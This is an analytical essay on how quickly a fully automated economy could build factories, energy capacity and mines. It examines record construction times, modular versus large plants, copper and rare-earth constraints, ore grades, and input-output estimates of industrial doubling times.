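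Something similar has happened with AI chips. According to Nvidia emails that became public in 2024, Musk had Nvidia send 12,000 chips meant for Tesla to his social network X, and Tesla received X's later deliveries in exchange. If, as Musk said, Tesla had nowhere to install the chips yet, the swap did Tesla little harm. Such a trade helps overall when the company giving up its place isn't ready to use the delivery.

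Money hasn't been enough to match the record build times either. Latitude Media reported that the largest cloud companies were on course to spend more than $400 billion in 2025 and still cited a shortage of capacity every quarter. Michael Thomas, whose company Cleanview tracks about 1,000 US data centres, told the publication that xAI was bringing power online fastest.

Yet the slower builders have kept up in total capacity by starting early and building several sites at once. In early November 2026, Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, had slightly more power for its chips than Colossus 2. Even ordinary projects in this industry are quick. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years.

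Robot crews would make the labour behind a record build much easier to repeat. A company can send its best welders to only one site at a time, but it could copy the software of its best robots to every site. Every project could then have experienced crews working all night. Where labour is the main cause of delay, average build times might approach or even beat today's records, though projects would still have to wait for equipment.

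### How far a record can be used as a bound

A record build shows that the minimum physically possible time for that kind of project is at most the time achieved. It doesn't limit how fast robots could build, because human crews got tired, made mistakes and had to fit around one another on a crowded site. Factories won't necessarily always take nine months just because the fastest human builders needed that long.

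Both build times have to cover the same steps, though. If Tesla's Shanghai factory took about nine months from permit to power, robots would have to cut the best human time by a third to two-thirds to reach Binder's three to six months. If it took six months, as he counts it, the upper end of his range would require no cut. Robots might manage cuts that large, particularly if designers planned the building for them, but the Shanghai factory supports his range less than it first appears.

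The records also don't show how fast a plant can be built if nobody has built one of its kind quickly. The fast builds above are mostly assembly plants and data centres, where crews put together equipment made in other factories. None of them is a large greenfield mine, and the quickest of the 127 mines in S&P Global's sample took six years from discovery to production. There is no comparably fast build of an advanced fab on record either, even in Taiwan.

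Applying a speed-up from one industry to another can mislead. Tianwan 6 was built about 1.6 times as fast as the median reactor, but the same speed-up in mine construction would open the average mine only about ten months sooner.

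## Can many small units be built faster than a few large plants?

An automated economy could favour technologies that come as many small identical units, rather than try to build every plant in record time. Researchers call these technologies granular, and solar panels and batteries are the standard examples. Lumpy technologies, such as reactors and large dams, come as a few large units. Most technologies fall in between.

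### Why small units can grow faster

Small units take less time on site because factories do most of the work and several crews can install them at once. They also start earning revenue sooner. A solar farm can sell power once its first rows are connected, but a reactor that is 95% complete can't produce any.

Repetition lowers costs too. The learning rate is the percentage by which cost falls each time the total number built doubles. If it is 10% for both small and large units, the tenth large unit costs about 30% less than the first, while the thousandth small unit costs about 65% less than the first small one, because reaching a thousand units takes about ten doublings and reaching ten takes just over three.

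A failure also does less damage when the units are small. If one of a company's 67 solar farms fails, the company loses 1.5% of its planned capacity, compared with 10% if one of ten reactors fails. But this only holds if failures are independent. A company that finds a design flaw after installing a million identical panels may have to replace them all.

### Evidence on size, speed and learning

*Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2020) tested these ideas on energy technologies from household devices to power stations. It measured granularity by the size or cost of a single unit and compared it with the technologies' other characteristics. In the table, R² is the share of the variation that unit size or cost accounts for. The sample sizes are rough estimates from the published significance levels.

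| Characteristic | R² | Technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Years to grow from 1% to 50% of the market | 0.22 | About 35 |
| Cost fall per doubling of total capacity | 0.33 | About 30 |
| Cost fall per doubling of the number of units | 0.33 | About 15 |
| Number of component parts | 0.77 | About 17 |
| Technical lifetime | 0.80 | About 20 |

Cheaper units spread faster on average, but unit cost explains only about a fifth of the differences in speed. Cars are fairly small but spread slowly because they needed roads and changed how people lived. Wilson and colleagues also didn't adjust for how profitable each technology was. The time a product takes to win half its market depends on demand as well as on how fast it can be built.

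The link with lifetime is much stronger, and they count short lifetimes as an advantage because better technology gets more chances to replace the equipment. Short lifetimes are partly a drawback for an economy trying to accumulate machines, since more of each year's output has to replace worn-out units.

Building bigger can also lower costs. Wilson and colleagues cite findings that larger plants account for almost three-quarters of the fall in the cost of US coal power between 1908 and 1970. Larger factories account for over a third of the fall in solar module costs between 2001 and 2012.

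The review *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) also reports that small-scale technologies such as wind and solar tend to have higher learning rates than coal or nuclear, with a mean of 23% for solar modules. But estimates for solar vary fourfold, and one review of more recent wind studies put the worldwide learning rate for wind at only 2–8%.

### Which projects run over

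Bent Flyvbjerg, an Oxford researcher who studies very large projects, has the best-known data on overruns. He told CleanTechnica (2024) that his group's database had grown from 258 projects in 2002 to over 16,000. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (2026) uses 11,011 projects to rank 23 project types by average cost overrun, adjusted for inflation and measured from the final investment decision. Solar farms have the smallest average overrun and nuclear waste stores the largest.

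The table also includes dam figures from *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), written for an inquiry into a Canadian hydropower scheme. The nuclear figures come from Flyvbjerg's 2023 book, as quoted in energyskeptic's *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy*.

| Project type | Average cost overrun | Average schedule overrun |
|---|---|---|
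| Solar farms | 1% | – |
| Rail stations | 43% | – |
| Hydroelectric dams | 96% (median 32%) | 42% (median 27%) |
| Nuclear plants | 120% | 65% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 233% | – |

For dams, the average is three times the median because a few projects go very badly wrong. The nuclear schedule figure is consistent with recent construction times. Adding 65% to the EIA's planning assumption of six years gives 9.9 years, close to the recent world average of 10.9.

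*The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2026) suggests that custom design causes extreme cost overruns and that modularity is a remedy. *Four Ways to Scale Up* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) describes a school-building programme in Nepal that used a few simple modular designs. Crews finished the schools in several districts within a year, then repeated the work across the country.

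Critics dispute how to measure an overrun. The construction researchers Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui argued in 2018 that overruns look larger when measured from an early budget, set before designers have settled what to build, than when measured from the signed contract. Flyvbjerg replies that the decision to go ahead was based on the early budget.

The average overrun also depends on the sample. *Should we build more large dams?* (2014) put it at 207% for nuclear plants, compared with 120% in the 2023 book. Western projects may also be overrepresented. Conversable Economist's *Infrastructure projects history of understated costs and overstated benefits* (2021) describes a sample of 2,062 public projects, with most of the data from the United States and Europe, where recent reactors have been slowest.

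Measuring from the investment decision probably makes solar look better than it is, because it leaves out the many planned farms that never get that far. Solar panels also became much cheaper over the period, which could hide cost overruns in the rest of the work.

The ranking also holds in other data. A 2025 Boston University study of ten kinds of energy project found that the average project cost 40% more than expected and finished almost two years late (Balkan Green Energy News, *Investment risk highest for nuclear power, lowest for solar*, 2025). Nuclear plants had the largest cost overruns and the longest delays. In a set of 350 power projects, Wilson and colleagues found that larger nuclear, hydro and thermal plants tended to have a higher risk of an overrun, while larger solar and wind projects tended to have a lower risk.

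### Adding 10 gigawatts

Suppose a country wants 10 GW of new generating capacity. It could build ten 1 GW reactors, starting two every six months and taking five years to build each, roughly the Chinese pace. Or it could build 67 solar farms of 150 MW each, starting them evenly over two years and taking two years to complete each one, including permits and batteries.

But at 2,000 kilowatt-hours a year per kilowatt, 10 GW of solar generates 20 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, while 10 GW of reactors running at 83.7% of capacity generates 73 TWh. Matching the reactors' output takes about 37 GW of solar, or 245 farms.

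| | 10 GW of solar | 37 GW of solar | 10 GW of reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First unit delivers | Year 2 | Year 2 | Year 5 |
| Last unit delivers | Year 4 | Year 4 | Year 7 |
| Yearly output when complete | 20 TWh | 73 TWh | 73 TWh |
| Total generated by end of year 5 | 40 TWh | 147 TWh | 0 |
| Total generated by end of year 7 | 80 TWh | 293 TWh | 73 TWh |

Before the first reactor starts, the larger solar programme generates as much electricity as the reactors produce in two years. The smaller programme has still generated slightly more than the reactors after seven years, but the reactors overtake it within about two months. The comparison's assumptions favour the reactors, because their five-year construction time starts at first concrete and excludes licensing. At the recent world average construction time, the first pair would open in year 11.

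To deliver the same steady supply, the solar farms would need to store about 16 hours of output for the night, or roughly 134 gigawatt-hours. That is more than three years of planned production at Tesla's battery factory in Shanghai. Battery losses would require perhaps a tenth more panels, and cloudy weeks would require more panels and batteries. Solar panels in an average location also produce less than those at sunny American sites, so matching the reactors there could take around 70 GW of solar.

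### Factories, land and grid connections

The panels for such a programme would be easy to get today, since 37 GW is only about 7% of the solar capacity the world added in 2025. An industry that doubled every year would soon need new factories, and not all of those can be built as many small units. A line that assembles modules is quick to set up, but the purified silicon (polysilicon) in the cells comes from large chemical plants that typically take two years or more to build. In 2021 module makers expanded faster than polysilicon producers, and the price of polysilicon rose several-fold. Solar glass comes from large furnaces that run day and night for years, so it is hard to add capacity in small steps.

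Land is another limit. At about six acres per megawatt, 37 GW would cover roughly 900 square kilometres, more than the land area of New York City. The farms can be spread out, but each site needs an owner willing to sell or lease.

Waiting for a grid connection could cancel most of the advantage. If the first solar farm needed the nearly five years that US projects typically take to get connected and start up, it would begin delivering power at about the same time as the first reactor, assuming the reactor's owner arranged a connection during construction. Solar farms that feed a factory or data centre directly could avoid the queue, and their small size makes them easier to match to one customer.

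### Small reactors as a test

Small modular reactors are an attempt to supply nuclear power from many small units. Each usually produces up to 300 MW, about a quarter to a third of a large reactor's output, and their builders hope to make most of the parts in factories.

Very few small modular reactors exist. According to the IEA, China operates one on land, Russia has one at sea, and nearly all reactors under construction are large. The World Nuclear Industry Status Report, as summarised by RenewEconomy, includes no small modular reactors in its lists of reactor start-ups and construction starts.

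At China's Changjiang site, a small reactor has already taken about as long to build as one with roughly ten times its output. Builders poured the first concrete for the large reactor in March 2021 and connected it to the grid on 1 August 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Third unit at Changjiang site commissioned* (2026). Work on the small one, the 125 MW Linglong One, began in July 2021, and in September 2026 engineers were still testing it before start-up. But Linglong One is the first of its kind, and China had already built several copies of the large design.

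Canada's first small reactor, at Darlington in Ontario, is also running late. In 2021 its owner, Ontario Power Generation, said the reactor could be finished as early as 2028, according to The Vanguard USA's *OPG* (2026). By November 2024 the company expected to finish it at the end of 2029, and later in October 2030. In November 2026 it said the reactor would miss that date and exceed its C$7.7 billion budget, and gave no new date, as World Nuclear News' *OPG set to revise timeline and cost of first SMR unit* (2026) reports. The company attributed the delay to engineering that the designer, GE Vernova Hitachi, has yet to finish. The designer said procurement, construction and market conditions contributed too. If the company is right, the delay comes from the kind of desk work AI might speed up.

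Two American developers started commercial nuclear projects in April 2026. Kairos Power is building a 50 MW plant in Tennessee. TerraPower says it will build its 345 MW reactor in Wyoming in 42 months, according to Hindustan Times' *America's First Commercial Nuclear-Power Projects in a Decade Just Broke Ground*. That would be faster than any recent Chinese reactor, and nobody has built this design before.

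Small reactors start with a cost disadvantage. Engineers often assume that a plant's cost grows with its capacity to the power of 0.6, so a reactor with a quarter of the output would cost 44% as much, or 1.74 times as much per kilowatt. If the cost of small reactors falls by 10% each time the number built doubles, they match large ones per kilowatt at about the 39th unit, assuming large ones get no cheaper. If it falls by 5%, they do so only at about the 1,800th. Orders are spread over many competing designs, so few designs are likely to reach even 39 units soon.

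### Mines, smelters and fabs

Small mines don't seem to open much faster than large ones, since MinEx Consulting found that a deposit's size made no significant difference. A small mine still needs its own drilling, permits and road, so opening ten small mines means doing most of that work ten times. Companies can open a large mine in stages and add processing units as they dig, which lets them start producing sooner but doesn't shorten the years before construction. Small mills tend to use more energy per tonne of ore and recover less of the metal.

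An aluminium smelter contains hundreds of identical cells, and operators can start them a few at a time. But for steel, Wilson and colleagues see no way to replace large plants with many small units. Electric furnaces come in much smaller sizes than blast furnaces, but many of them melt scrap, and an economy that doubled every year would soon need far more steel than its scrap could supply. Small furnaces also waste more heat, because they have more surface for each tonne they hold.

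In VerWey's data, very large fabs took about as long to build as others, so choosing a smaller one would probably save little time. It would also leave expensive equipment underused, because an advanced lithography machine can print well over a hundred wafers an hour and costs the same however few it prints. A Japanese project called Minimal Fab uses small tools that process wafers half an inch across. These suit prototypes and small batches, but a standard wafer has more than 500 times the area. For mass production, chipmakers get some of the benefit of small units by opening a fab with some of its tools and adding the rest while the first ones bring in revenue.

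## Does a rapid buildout need new mines?

Whether a rapid buildout needs new mines depends on its size. Existing mines produce enough metal for 100 million humanoid robots, except for the rare earths in their magnets. Doubling the world's electricity capacity with solar panels would take almost four years' output of copper, so other users would have to give up some of theirs. Doubling everything that contains copper would take about 35 years' output, so it would require new mines or a switch to other metals.

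### Metal for 100 million robots

A robot that works around the clock puts in the hours of about four people, so 100 million robots could replace about 400 million workers, more than twice the US workforce. According to Nikolic's *The next commodity battleground*, a humanoid robot weighing 50 to 90 kg contains 17–25 kg of aluminium, 4–8 kg of copper, 4–8 kg of battery metals and 1–2 kg of rare earths. Steel, plastics and other parts make up the rest.

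The table below compares the materials needed for 100 million robots with a year of world production. It uses the upper end of Nikolic's ranges for aluminium and copper.

| Metal | Per robot | 100 million robots | World total per year | Share of a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | At most 64 kg | 6.4 million tonnes | 1,200 million tonnes of iron | 0.5% |
| Aluminium | 25 kg | 2.5 million tonnes | 88 million tonnes | 3% |
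| Copper | 8 kg | 0.8 million tonnes | 23 million tonnes | 3.5% |
| Lithium | 0.4 kg | 0.04 million tonnes | 0.24 million tonnes | 16% |
| Neodymium magnets | 4 kg | 0.41 million tonnes | 0.22 million tonnes | 190% |

The steel row counts everything in a 90 kg robot as steel except the smallest listed amounts of the other metals, so it is certainly too high. The copper total is mine production in 2025, from the US Geological Survey (USGS) data sheet *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026). The robots would need about half as much copper as mines lost to accidents and other disruptions that year, which *Acid test* puts at 1.5 million tonnes. S&P Global's *Substantial Shortfall in Copper Supply Widens* (2026) estimates that even a billion humanoid robots in operation by 2040 would need only about 1.6 million tonnes of copper a year, or 6% of current demand.

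Cleary, who manages a fund that invests in mining companies, quotes a Morgan Stanley estimate of 2 kg of lithium per robot. This probably refers to lithium carbonate, which is less than a fifth lithium by weight. The robots would then use a share of a year's lithium close to the 14% implied by Adamas Intelligence's *The mountains of metals needed for 10 billion humanoid robots*. If the estimate meant pure lithium, they would use more than 80%.

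Magnets are the main problem. Adamas Intelligence, a rare-earth research firm, estimates that 10 billion robots would take 186 years of current neodymium magnet production, so 100 million would take 1.9 years. Cleary's figures give about 1.4 years. Electric cars and wind turbines need the same magnets, so if half of all production went to robots, 100 million would take about three to four years. If a robot lasts seven years on average, as Nikolic assumes, replacing a seventh of the fleet each year would take about a quarter of today's magnet output, unless manufacturers reused the old magnets.

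### Metals that come with other metals

Magnets that work at high temperatures also need dysprosium, a rare earth that makes up 2–4% of their mass. Rare earths occur together in fixed proportions in each deposit, so a mine can't produce more dysprosium without producing more of the others. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that miners have to process 50 to 100 tonnes of rare earth material for each tonne of dysprosium.

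If every magnet in 100 million robots contained that much dysprosium, the robots would need 8,000 to 16,000 tonnes of it. To supply that, miners would have to produce 0.4 to 1.6 million tonnes of rare earths, or one to four years of current world output, and stockpile or throw away most of it. Robot motors may not all run hot enough to need so much, and high prices would encourage manufacturers to use less. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, cites a US Department of Energy estimate that doubling the price would cut the heavy rare earth content of some magnets by about 43%.

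Engineers could also avoid rare earths altogether, but ferrite magnets, the common alternative, have only about a tenth of the magnetic strength of rare-earth magnets. Induction motors need no permanent magnets, but Adamas Intelligence warns that switching to them would increase demand for copper.

Cobalt has a similar supply problem because almost all of it comes from copper and nickel mines. A higher cobalt price does little to increase supply if copper and nickel miners have no other reason to expand. Governments can also restrict supply. The Tribune's *Critical mineral concerns shift from meeting demand to securing supply chains* (2026) reports that an export quota in the Democratic Republic of Congo is projected to cause a shortage. But battery makers can avoid cobalt by using lithium iron phosphate, as many already do.

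Iridium is harder to do without in some equipment. One type of hydrogen plant needs about 400 kg per gigawatt, though another type, the alkaline electrolyser, needs none. The world produces only 7 or 8 tonnes of iridium a year, enough for about 19 GW of the first type.

### Doubling electricity capacity

The world has roughly 10,000 GW of generating capacity. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that 3.6 billion megawatts of solar power would require 20 billion tonnes of copper, or about 5.6 tonnes per megawatt. At that rate, adding another 10,000 GW of solar would take 56 million tonnes, or 2.4 years of the world's copper mine output.

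But solar panels produce less electricity per gigawatt than the average power plant. Matching the roughly 31,000 TWh that the world generates each year would take about 15,500 GW of panels at US sunshine levels. That raises the copper requirement to 86 million tonnes, or 3.7 years of output. Less sunny sites would need more panels. Some estimates of solar's copper use are about half as high, though, and gas plants need much less copper per megawatt.

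The speed of the buildout matters as much as the total. Supplying 86 million tonnes over ten years would take 37% of mine output each year. Supplying it over four years would take 94%, leaving almost nothing for cars, buildings or the machines that would use the new electricity.

Copper could be tight even with ordinary growth. *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion* (2026) models the supply of transformers, solar inverters and similar equipment. In its baseline, copper use rises from 73% of the model's limit in 2025 to 100% from 2027 onwards. Steel use reaches 92.5% of its limit in 2030. At first, shortages appear mainly in inverters and other equipment, because the model gives transformers priority.

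### Doubling everything

Binder estimates that people have mined about 800 million tonnes of copper so far and that nearly all of it is still in use. The total fits Flanagan's figure of 600 million tonnes up to 2015, plus ten years of mining at a little over 20 million tonnes a year. Doubling the world's stock of buildings, machines and infrastructure with the same materials would therefore take another 800 million tonnes, or about 35 years of current mine output. If a third of the copper mined so far has ended up in landfill, it would take 23 years of output.

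Industry could grow without doubling the copper in houses and cars. In the US, according to Flanagan, 42% of copper goes into buildings, 23% into electrical and electronic products, 18% into transport equipment, 10% into consumer and general products and 7% into industrial machinery. If the world's existing copper is divided the same way, machinery and electrical products contain about 240 million tonnes, or ten years of mine output. Industry as a whole probably contains more, because factory wiring counts as part of a building.

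To double that smaller stock in one year, mines would have to produce ten times as much copper as they do now, even if nobody else got any. To double it in five years, they would have to produce about twice as much as they do now.

### Metal without new mines

Industry could get some copper by outbidding other buyers. If the world divides its copper among uses in the same proportions as the US, diverting all the copper that goes into vehicles and consumer goods, and half of what goes into buildings, would free almost half of the 28 million tonnes of refined copper consumed each year. Governments have diverted copper from these uses in wartime. People would have fewer cars and appliances while the diversion lasted.

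Recycling supplies less additional copper than its share of use suggests. Recycled copper meets about a third of world use, according to *Artificial Intelligence*. But in the US, Flanagan reports, only 160,000 of the 920,000 tonnes recovered from scrap in 2025 came from old products. The rest was factory offcuts, which had already been counted as copper supply. Even old scrap doesn't add to the total stock, because a new motor made from a worn-out one only replaces it.

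Stockpiles are small. US producers, consumers and metal exchanges held 450,000 tonnes of refined copper at the end of 2025, more than three times as much as a year earlier. That would cover world consumption for about six days.

Expanding existing mines would add more. *Acid test* reports that in one year the IEA raised its outlook for copper supply in 2035 by almost 650,000 tonnes for the Democratic Republic of Congo and Zambia together, and by almost 300,000 tonnes for Peru. These increases equal about 4% of current mine output and come partly from expansions and life extensions at working mines. Expanded mines also need supplies, which can run short. More than 15% of newly mined copper comes from mines that use sulphuric acid to dissolve it from ore. After the closure of the Strait of Hormuz and a Chinese export ban, some producers had only 30 to 60 days of acid or sulphur left.

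Extra smelters wouldn't help much at present. Miners normally pay smelters to process their ore, but the benchmark fee for 2026 is zero, the lowest ever, because China has built more smelters than the world's mines can supply.

Aluminium is the most promising substitute for copper. It has 61% of copper's conductivity and about a third of its density, so an aluminium cable carrying the same current needs 1.6 times the cross-sectional area but weighs half as much. Most overhead power lines already use it. Binder estimates that motors and transformers wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times as large and heavy. Replacing 20 million tonnes of copper would take around 10 million tonnes of aluminium, about 11% of a year's demand. Smelting it would use 150 TWh, or 0.5% of the world's annual electricity.

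Buyers don't always switch materials when prices favour it. Traders have long expected buyers to switch from copper to aluminium on a large scale when copper costs three times as much. *Artificial Intelligence* argues that companies respond to high prices mostly by using less of a material rather than replacing it.

### Taking apart what already exists

An automated economy could also dismantle buildings and machines it didn't need. Binder modelled this by letting a planner demolish any industry's capital and recover some of its components. Even when the planner could recover an unrealistically large share, energy output doubled at most a few months sooner.

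Most buildings and machines produce things people need, so the planner couldn't take them apart without lowering living standards. Much of the surplus is housing, which isn't useful for making factories. Postponing purchases of durable goods such as cars also had a negligible effect, because they make up less than 2% of consumption.

This result may not hold if copper is the main shortage, because Binder's model recovers broad categories such as construction, machinery and electronics, not individual metals. If 42% of the world's copper is in buildings, they hold roughly 340 million tonnes, or 15 years of mine output. Most of that is probably wiring in occupied buildings, but plastic can replace copper water pipes. Crews of cheap robots could strip out a lot of pipes, though they would need each household's permission.

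### Copper supply up to 2035

Forecasters already expect a copper shortage, even without an industrial explosion. IEA's *Outlook for key minerals*, from its 2025 report, projected that mines would supply 30% less copper in 2035 than the world needs. A year later the IEA cut its estimate of the gap to 25%, mostly because of new projects in Africa. The IEA doesn't count the Resolution mine in Arizona because of the legal disputes over it.

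S&P Global's *Copper in the Age of AI* (2026) projects that copper demand will rise from 28 million tonnes in 2025 to 42 million in 2040, leaving a shortfall of 10 million. According to Mugglehead's *S&P Global predicts major rise in copper demand brought on by AI*, the study projects that supply will peak at 33 million tonnes in 2030. Mining companies including BHP, Rio Tinto and Resolution Copper supported the study, though S&P Global says the analysis is its own. The IEA expects demand to grow by about 7 million tonnes by 2040, half the increase S&P Global projects.

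These gaps would occur if nothing else changed. In practice, prices would rise until some buyers used less copper and some mine owners built more. But miners have been slow to respond. World mine output stayed at about 23 million tonnes in 2025 while the price reached records, passing $12,000 a tonne in December and $14,000 the following May.

Money doesn't seem to be the obstacle. The IEA estimates that copper mining and refining need about $310 billion of investment through 2040. The largest cloud companies were on course to spend more than that in 2025 alone.

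### Falling ore grades

The grade of mined copper ore, meaning the share of it that is copper, has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to about 0.5% today, so producing a tonne of copper now takes about 200 tonnes of ore instead of 50. In Chile, grades fell by 25% between 2003 and 2013, while energy use at the mines rose by 46%.

Binder assumes that the capital needed to mine a tonne of copper rises in proportion to the amount of ore it takes. He uses data on known deposits to estimate how far ore grades would fall if the economy grew with today's materials. The table's figures for copper still to mine are based on an assumed 800 million tonnes for each extra copy of today's economy, and its ore figures are based on the assumption that mills recover all the copper.

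| Size of economy | Copper still to mine | Grade of the last ore mined | Ore per tonne of copper | Capital per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | – | About 0.5% | 200 tonnes | 1 |
| 2 times | 800 million tonnes | 0.37% | 270 tonnes | 1.4 |
| 5 times | 3,200 million tonnes | 0.25% | 400 tonnes | 2.0 |
| 10 times | 7,200 million tonnes | 0.15% | 670 tonnes | 3.3 |

Copper reserves, the copper that companies could mine profitably today, are 980 million tonnes, enough for one doubling but not a second. Flanagan reports that known deposits held 1.5 billion tonnes of unmined copper in 2015 and that undiscovered deposits probably held another 3.5 billion. An economy ten times the size of today's would therefore need more copper than the USGS expects to be found on land.

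Mining much poorer rock may not be a solution because of the mineralogical barrier. Above a grade of about 0.1%, copper forms separate mineral grains that a mill can crush free and float off. Below that grade, copper atoms sit inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting them requires breaking down the rock chemically. Binder quotes estimates that this would take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Brian Skinner, who proposed the barrier in 1976, argued that little rock lies between the two types. Ordinary milling becomes impractical at a higher grade, about 0.2%, so the ore in the last row of the table is already too poor for today's mills to process well.

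*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is more optimistic. It notes that the continental crust is about 0.006% copper and argues that better technology might extract enough of it for a hundredfold increase in energy use. But that grade is far below the barrier, and the 20 billion tonnes of copper that the paper's solar calculation requires is four times the USGS estimate of all unmined copper in known and undiscovered deposits. The claim therefore depends on a new way of extracting copper, or on using much less of it.

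The seabed is another possible source. Metal-rich nodules in one part of the Pacific hold about 230 million tonnes of copper, equal to about ten years of world mine output, and more nickel than all reserves on land. Ships could collect them without drilling or blasting. Nobody has mined them commercially, and the international regulator hasn't finished its rules for mining them.

Iron and aluminium face no such barrier. Binder estimates that an economy ten times larger would raise the capital needed per tonne of either metal by only 40%, though iron and bauxite mines would still have to expand.

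### Does running down the ore slow growth?

Binder estimates that falling ore grades would lower the fastest possible growth rate by only about 0.02 a year, from 0.79 to 0.77, lengthening the doubling time by about eight days. The effect is small because mining makes up only about 4% of the supply chain for investment goods, so even a large rise in its costs adds little to the total. Substitution, which his estimate ignores, would make the effect smaller still. In Forethought's interview *How fast is post-AGI growth*, he argues more generally that scarce raw materials aren't a hard barrier.

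But his calculation treats scarcity as a higher cost. In it, an economy that needs twice as much mining equipment per tonne builds twice as much and gets the copper, without waiting the sixteen years an average new mine takes.

As a rough calculation, suppose machinery and electrical products take 30% of the 28 million tonnes of copper the world uses each year, or 8.4 million tonnes. Diverting copper to them from vehicles, consumer goods and half of construction would raise that to about 22 million tonnes, or 2.6 times as much. If engineers also replaced half the copper in each product with aluminium, manufacturers could build 5.3 times as much machinery and electrical equipment as today.

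If industry doubled every year, it would reach that limit in about 2.4 years. The average mine takes 2.3 years to build even after its studies, permits and funding are finished, so only expansions that owners started almost immediately would be ready by then. Raising copper supply by half would allow about seven more months of growth. If industry doubled every four years instead, it would reach the limit after nearly ten years, long enough to expand many mines and open a few new ones.

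The result depends heavily on how much copper aluminium can replace. If engineers could replace 90% of it, yearly doubling could continue for about 4.7 years before industry ran out of copper. They would have to redesign and test motors, transformers and electronics while production was growing fast. Binder's 0.02 is plausible for an economy that has already made this switch or has been opening mines for a decade. In the first few years after full automation, a copper shortage could slow growth much more than that figure implies.

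## How fast could a fully automated industry double in size?

If robots and AI did all the work and new plants took no time to build, industry could double in a little under a year. Binder calculated this for the United States from government statistics, and Davidson and Hadshar reached a similar figure by simpler methods. Binder's figure is for an industry that already has the best mix of factories for growth, and he thinks the US would take several years to reach that mix.

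### The von Neumann growth rate

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. Suppose an economy owns 200 machines and has only two industries, one making machines and one making materials, and robots do all the work for free.

| Industry | Machines in use | Material used up in a year | Output in a year |
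|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 100 | 50 tonnes | 100 machines |
| Materials | 100 | None | 50 tonnes |

The economy has 200 machines and makes 100 new ones a year. If a tenth of its machines wear out each year, 20 of the new ones replace them and the other 80 add to the stock, so the growth rate is 80/200, or 0.4 a year. New machines start work as soon as they are finished, so growth compounds continuously. The doubling time is therefore 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the growth rate, or about 1.7 years.

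The growth rate depends on how the economy divides its machines. If 150 of them made materials and only 50 made machines, the economy would produce 50 new machines a year and pile up material it couldn't use. After replacing worn-out machines, it would grow by only 15% a year. The von Neumann growth rate is the rate under the division that gives the fastest growth, which in this economy is half and half.

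If the machines ran twice as long each day and still wore out at the same yearly rate, the economy would make 200 new ones a year and grow at a rate of 0.9 a year, more than twice as fast as before.

We can write the same calculation as equations. Let x₁ be the yearly output of machines, x₂ the yearly output of materials in tonnes, and g the growth rate:

x₁ = (g + 0.1) × (x₁ + 2x₂)

x₂ = 0.5 × x₁

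Making one machine a year takes one machine, and making one tonne of material a year takes two, so an economy that makes x₁ machines and x₂ tonnes of material a year needs a stock of x₁ + 2x₂ machines. Machine output has to cover growth in that stock plus the tenth that wears out each year, so x₁ = (g + 0.1)(x₁ + 2x₂), where g is the annual growth rate. The machine industry uses half a tonne of material for each machine, so x₂ = 0.5x₁. Substituting this into the first equation gives 1 = 2 × (g + 0.1), so g is 0.4, or 40% a year. A model of a real economy needs an equation for every industry, and a computer finds the growth rate and the mix of industries that satisfy them all.

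### Binder's estimate for the United States

The numbers for a real economy come from input-output tables, official statistics on what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. Binder recounts that in 1945 Leontief used it to project how much steel the US would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points of the actual figure. Military planners later used the method to study how quickly industry could prepare for war.

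*The AI Industrial Explosion* uses the 2017 US tables, the latest with this much detail, and covers the 398 industries that Binder could match to a product. The tables show, for example, how many dollars of steel go into each dollar of cars. Binder used other statistics to find what buildings and equipment each industry owns and how fast they wear out. He also included roads, water systems and public power companies, which raised the total capital from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

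Leaving out wages treats labour as free, so Binder then added the cost of replacing workers. He assumed that a $30,000 robot body does the work of about four full-time employees, and that a server with eight AI chips, costing $425,000 including its share of the data centre, does the mental work of about 130. The table gives the resulting annual growth rates before any allowance for build times.

| How hard plants run | Free labour | Robots and computing included | Both ten times as expensive | Doubling time with robots and computing included |
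|---|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 1.2 years |
| Full capacity within current shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.97 years |
| Around the clock, with normal downtime | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.88 years |
| Every hour of the week, no downtime | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 | 0.55 years |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two rows, because robots could do maintenance faster than people, but equipment would still need to cool and tools would still wear out. Running plants harder may also wear them out faster. He estimates that if wear rose in proportion to output, growth would be about 0.025 a year lower in the third row and 0.09 lower in the last.

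Today's economy grows much more slowly mainly because people consume about four-fifths of what it makes, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. Building many more factories wouldn't help, because there would be nobody to work in them. In the fastest-growing economy, construction would rise from 4.7% of output to 19.5%, machinery from 1.1% to 17.1% and basic metals from 0.6% to 6.7%. Robots would account for only 1.4% and data centres for 0.5%.

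A table in Binder's later article shows that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would lengthen the doubling time from 0.88 years to 1.5, although he says the increase would make no significant difference. He takes the computing needed to match a human brain from a 2020 estimate by Joseph Carlsmith, whose plausible range covers a factor of 10,000, so costs could be much more than ten times higher. They could also be much lower, and the cost of a given level of AI ability has been falling quickly. Posting as djbinder, Binder accepted that AI needing a thousand times as much computing could slow growth a lot, but he didn't expect that to last.

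### Other rich countries and other kinds of power

Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries, using coarser tables with 45 industries. He set aside Ireland, where multinational companies book profits from elsewhere, and the UK, whose capital figures look unreliable. Growth rates in the other 16 average 0.54 a year, which means doubling in 1.3 years. Germany is slowest at 0.39 and France fastest at 0.68. The US rate is also 0.54 by this method, compared with 0.61 from the detailed tables, so more detail would probably raise the other countries' rates too.

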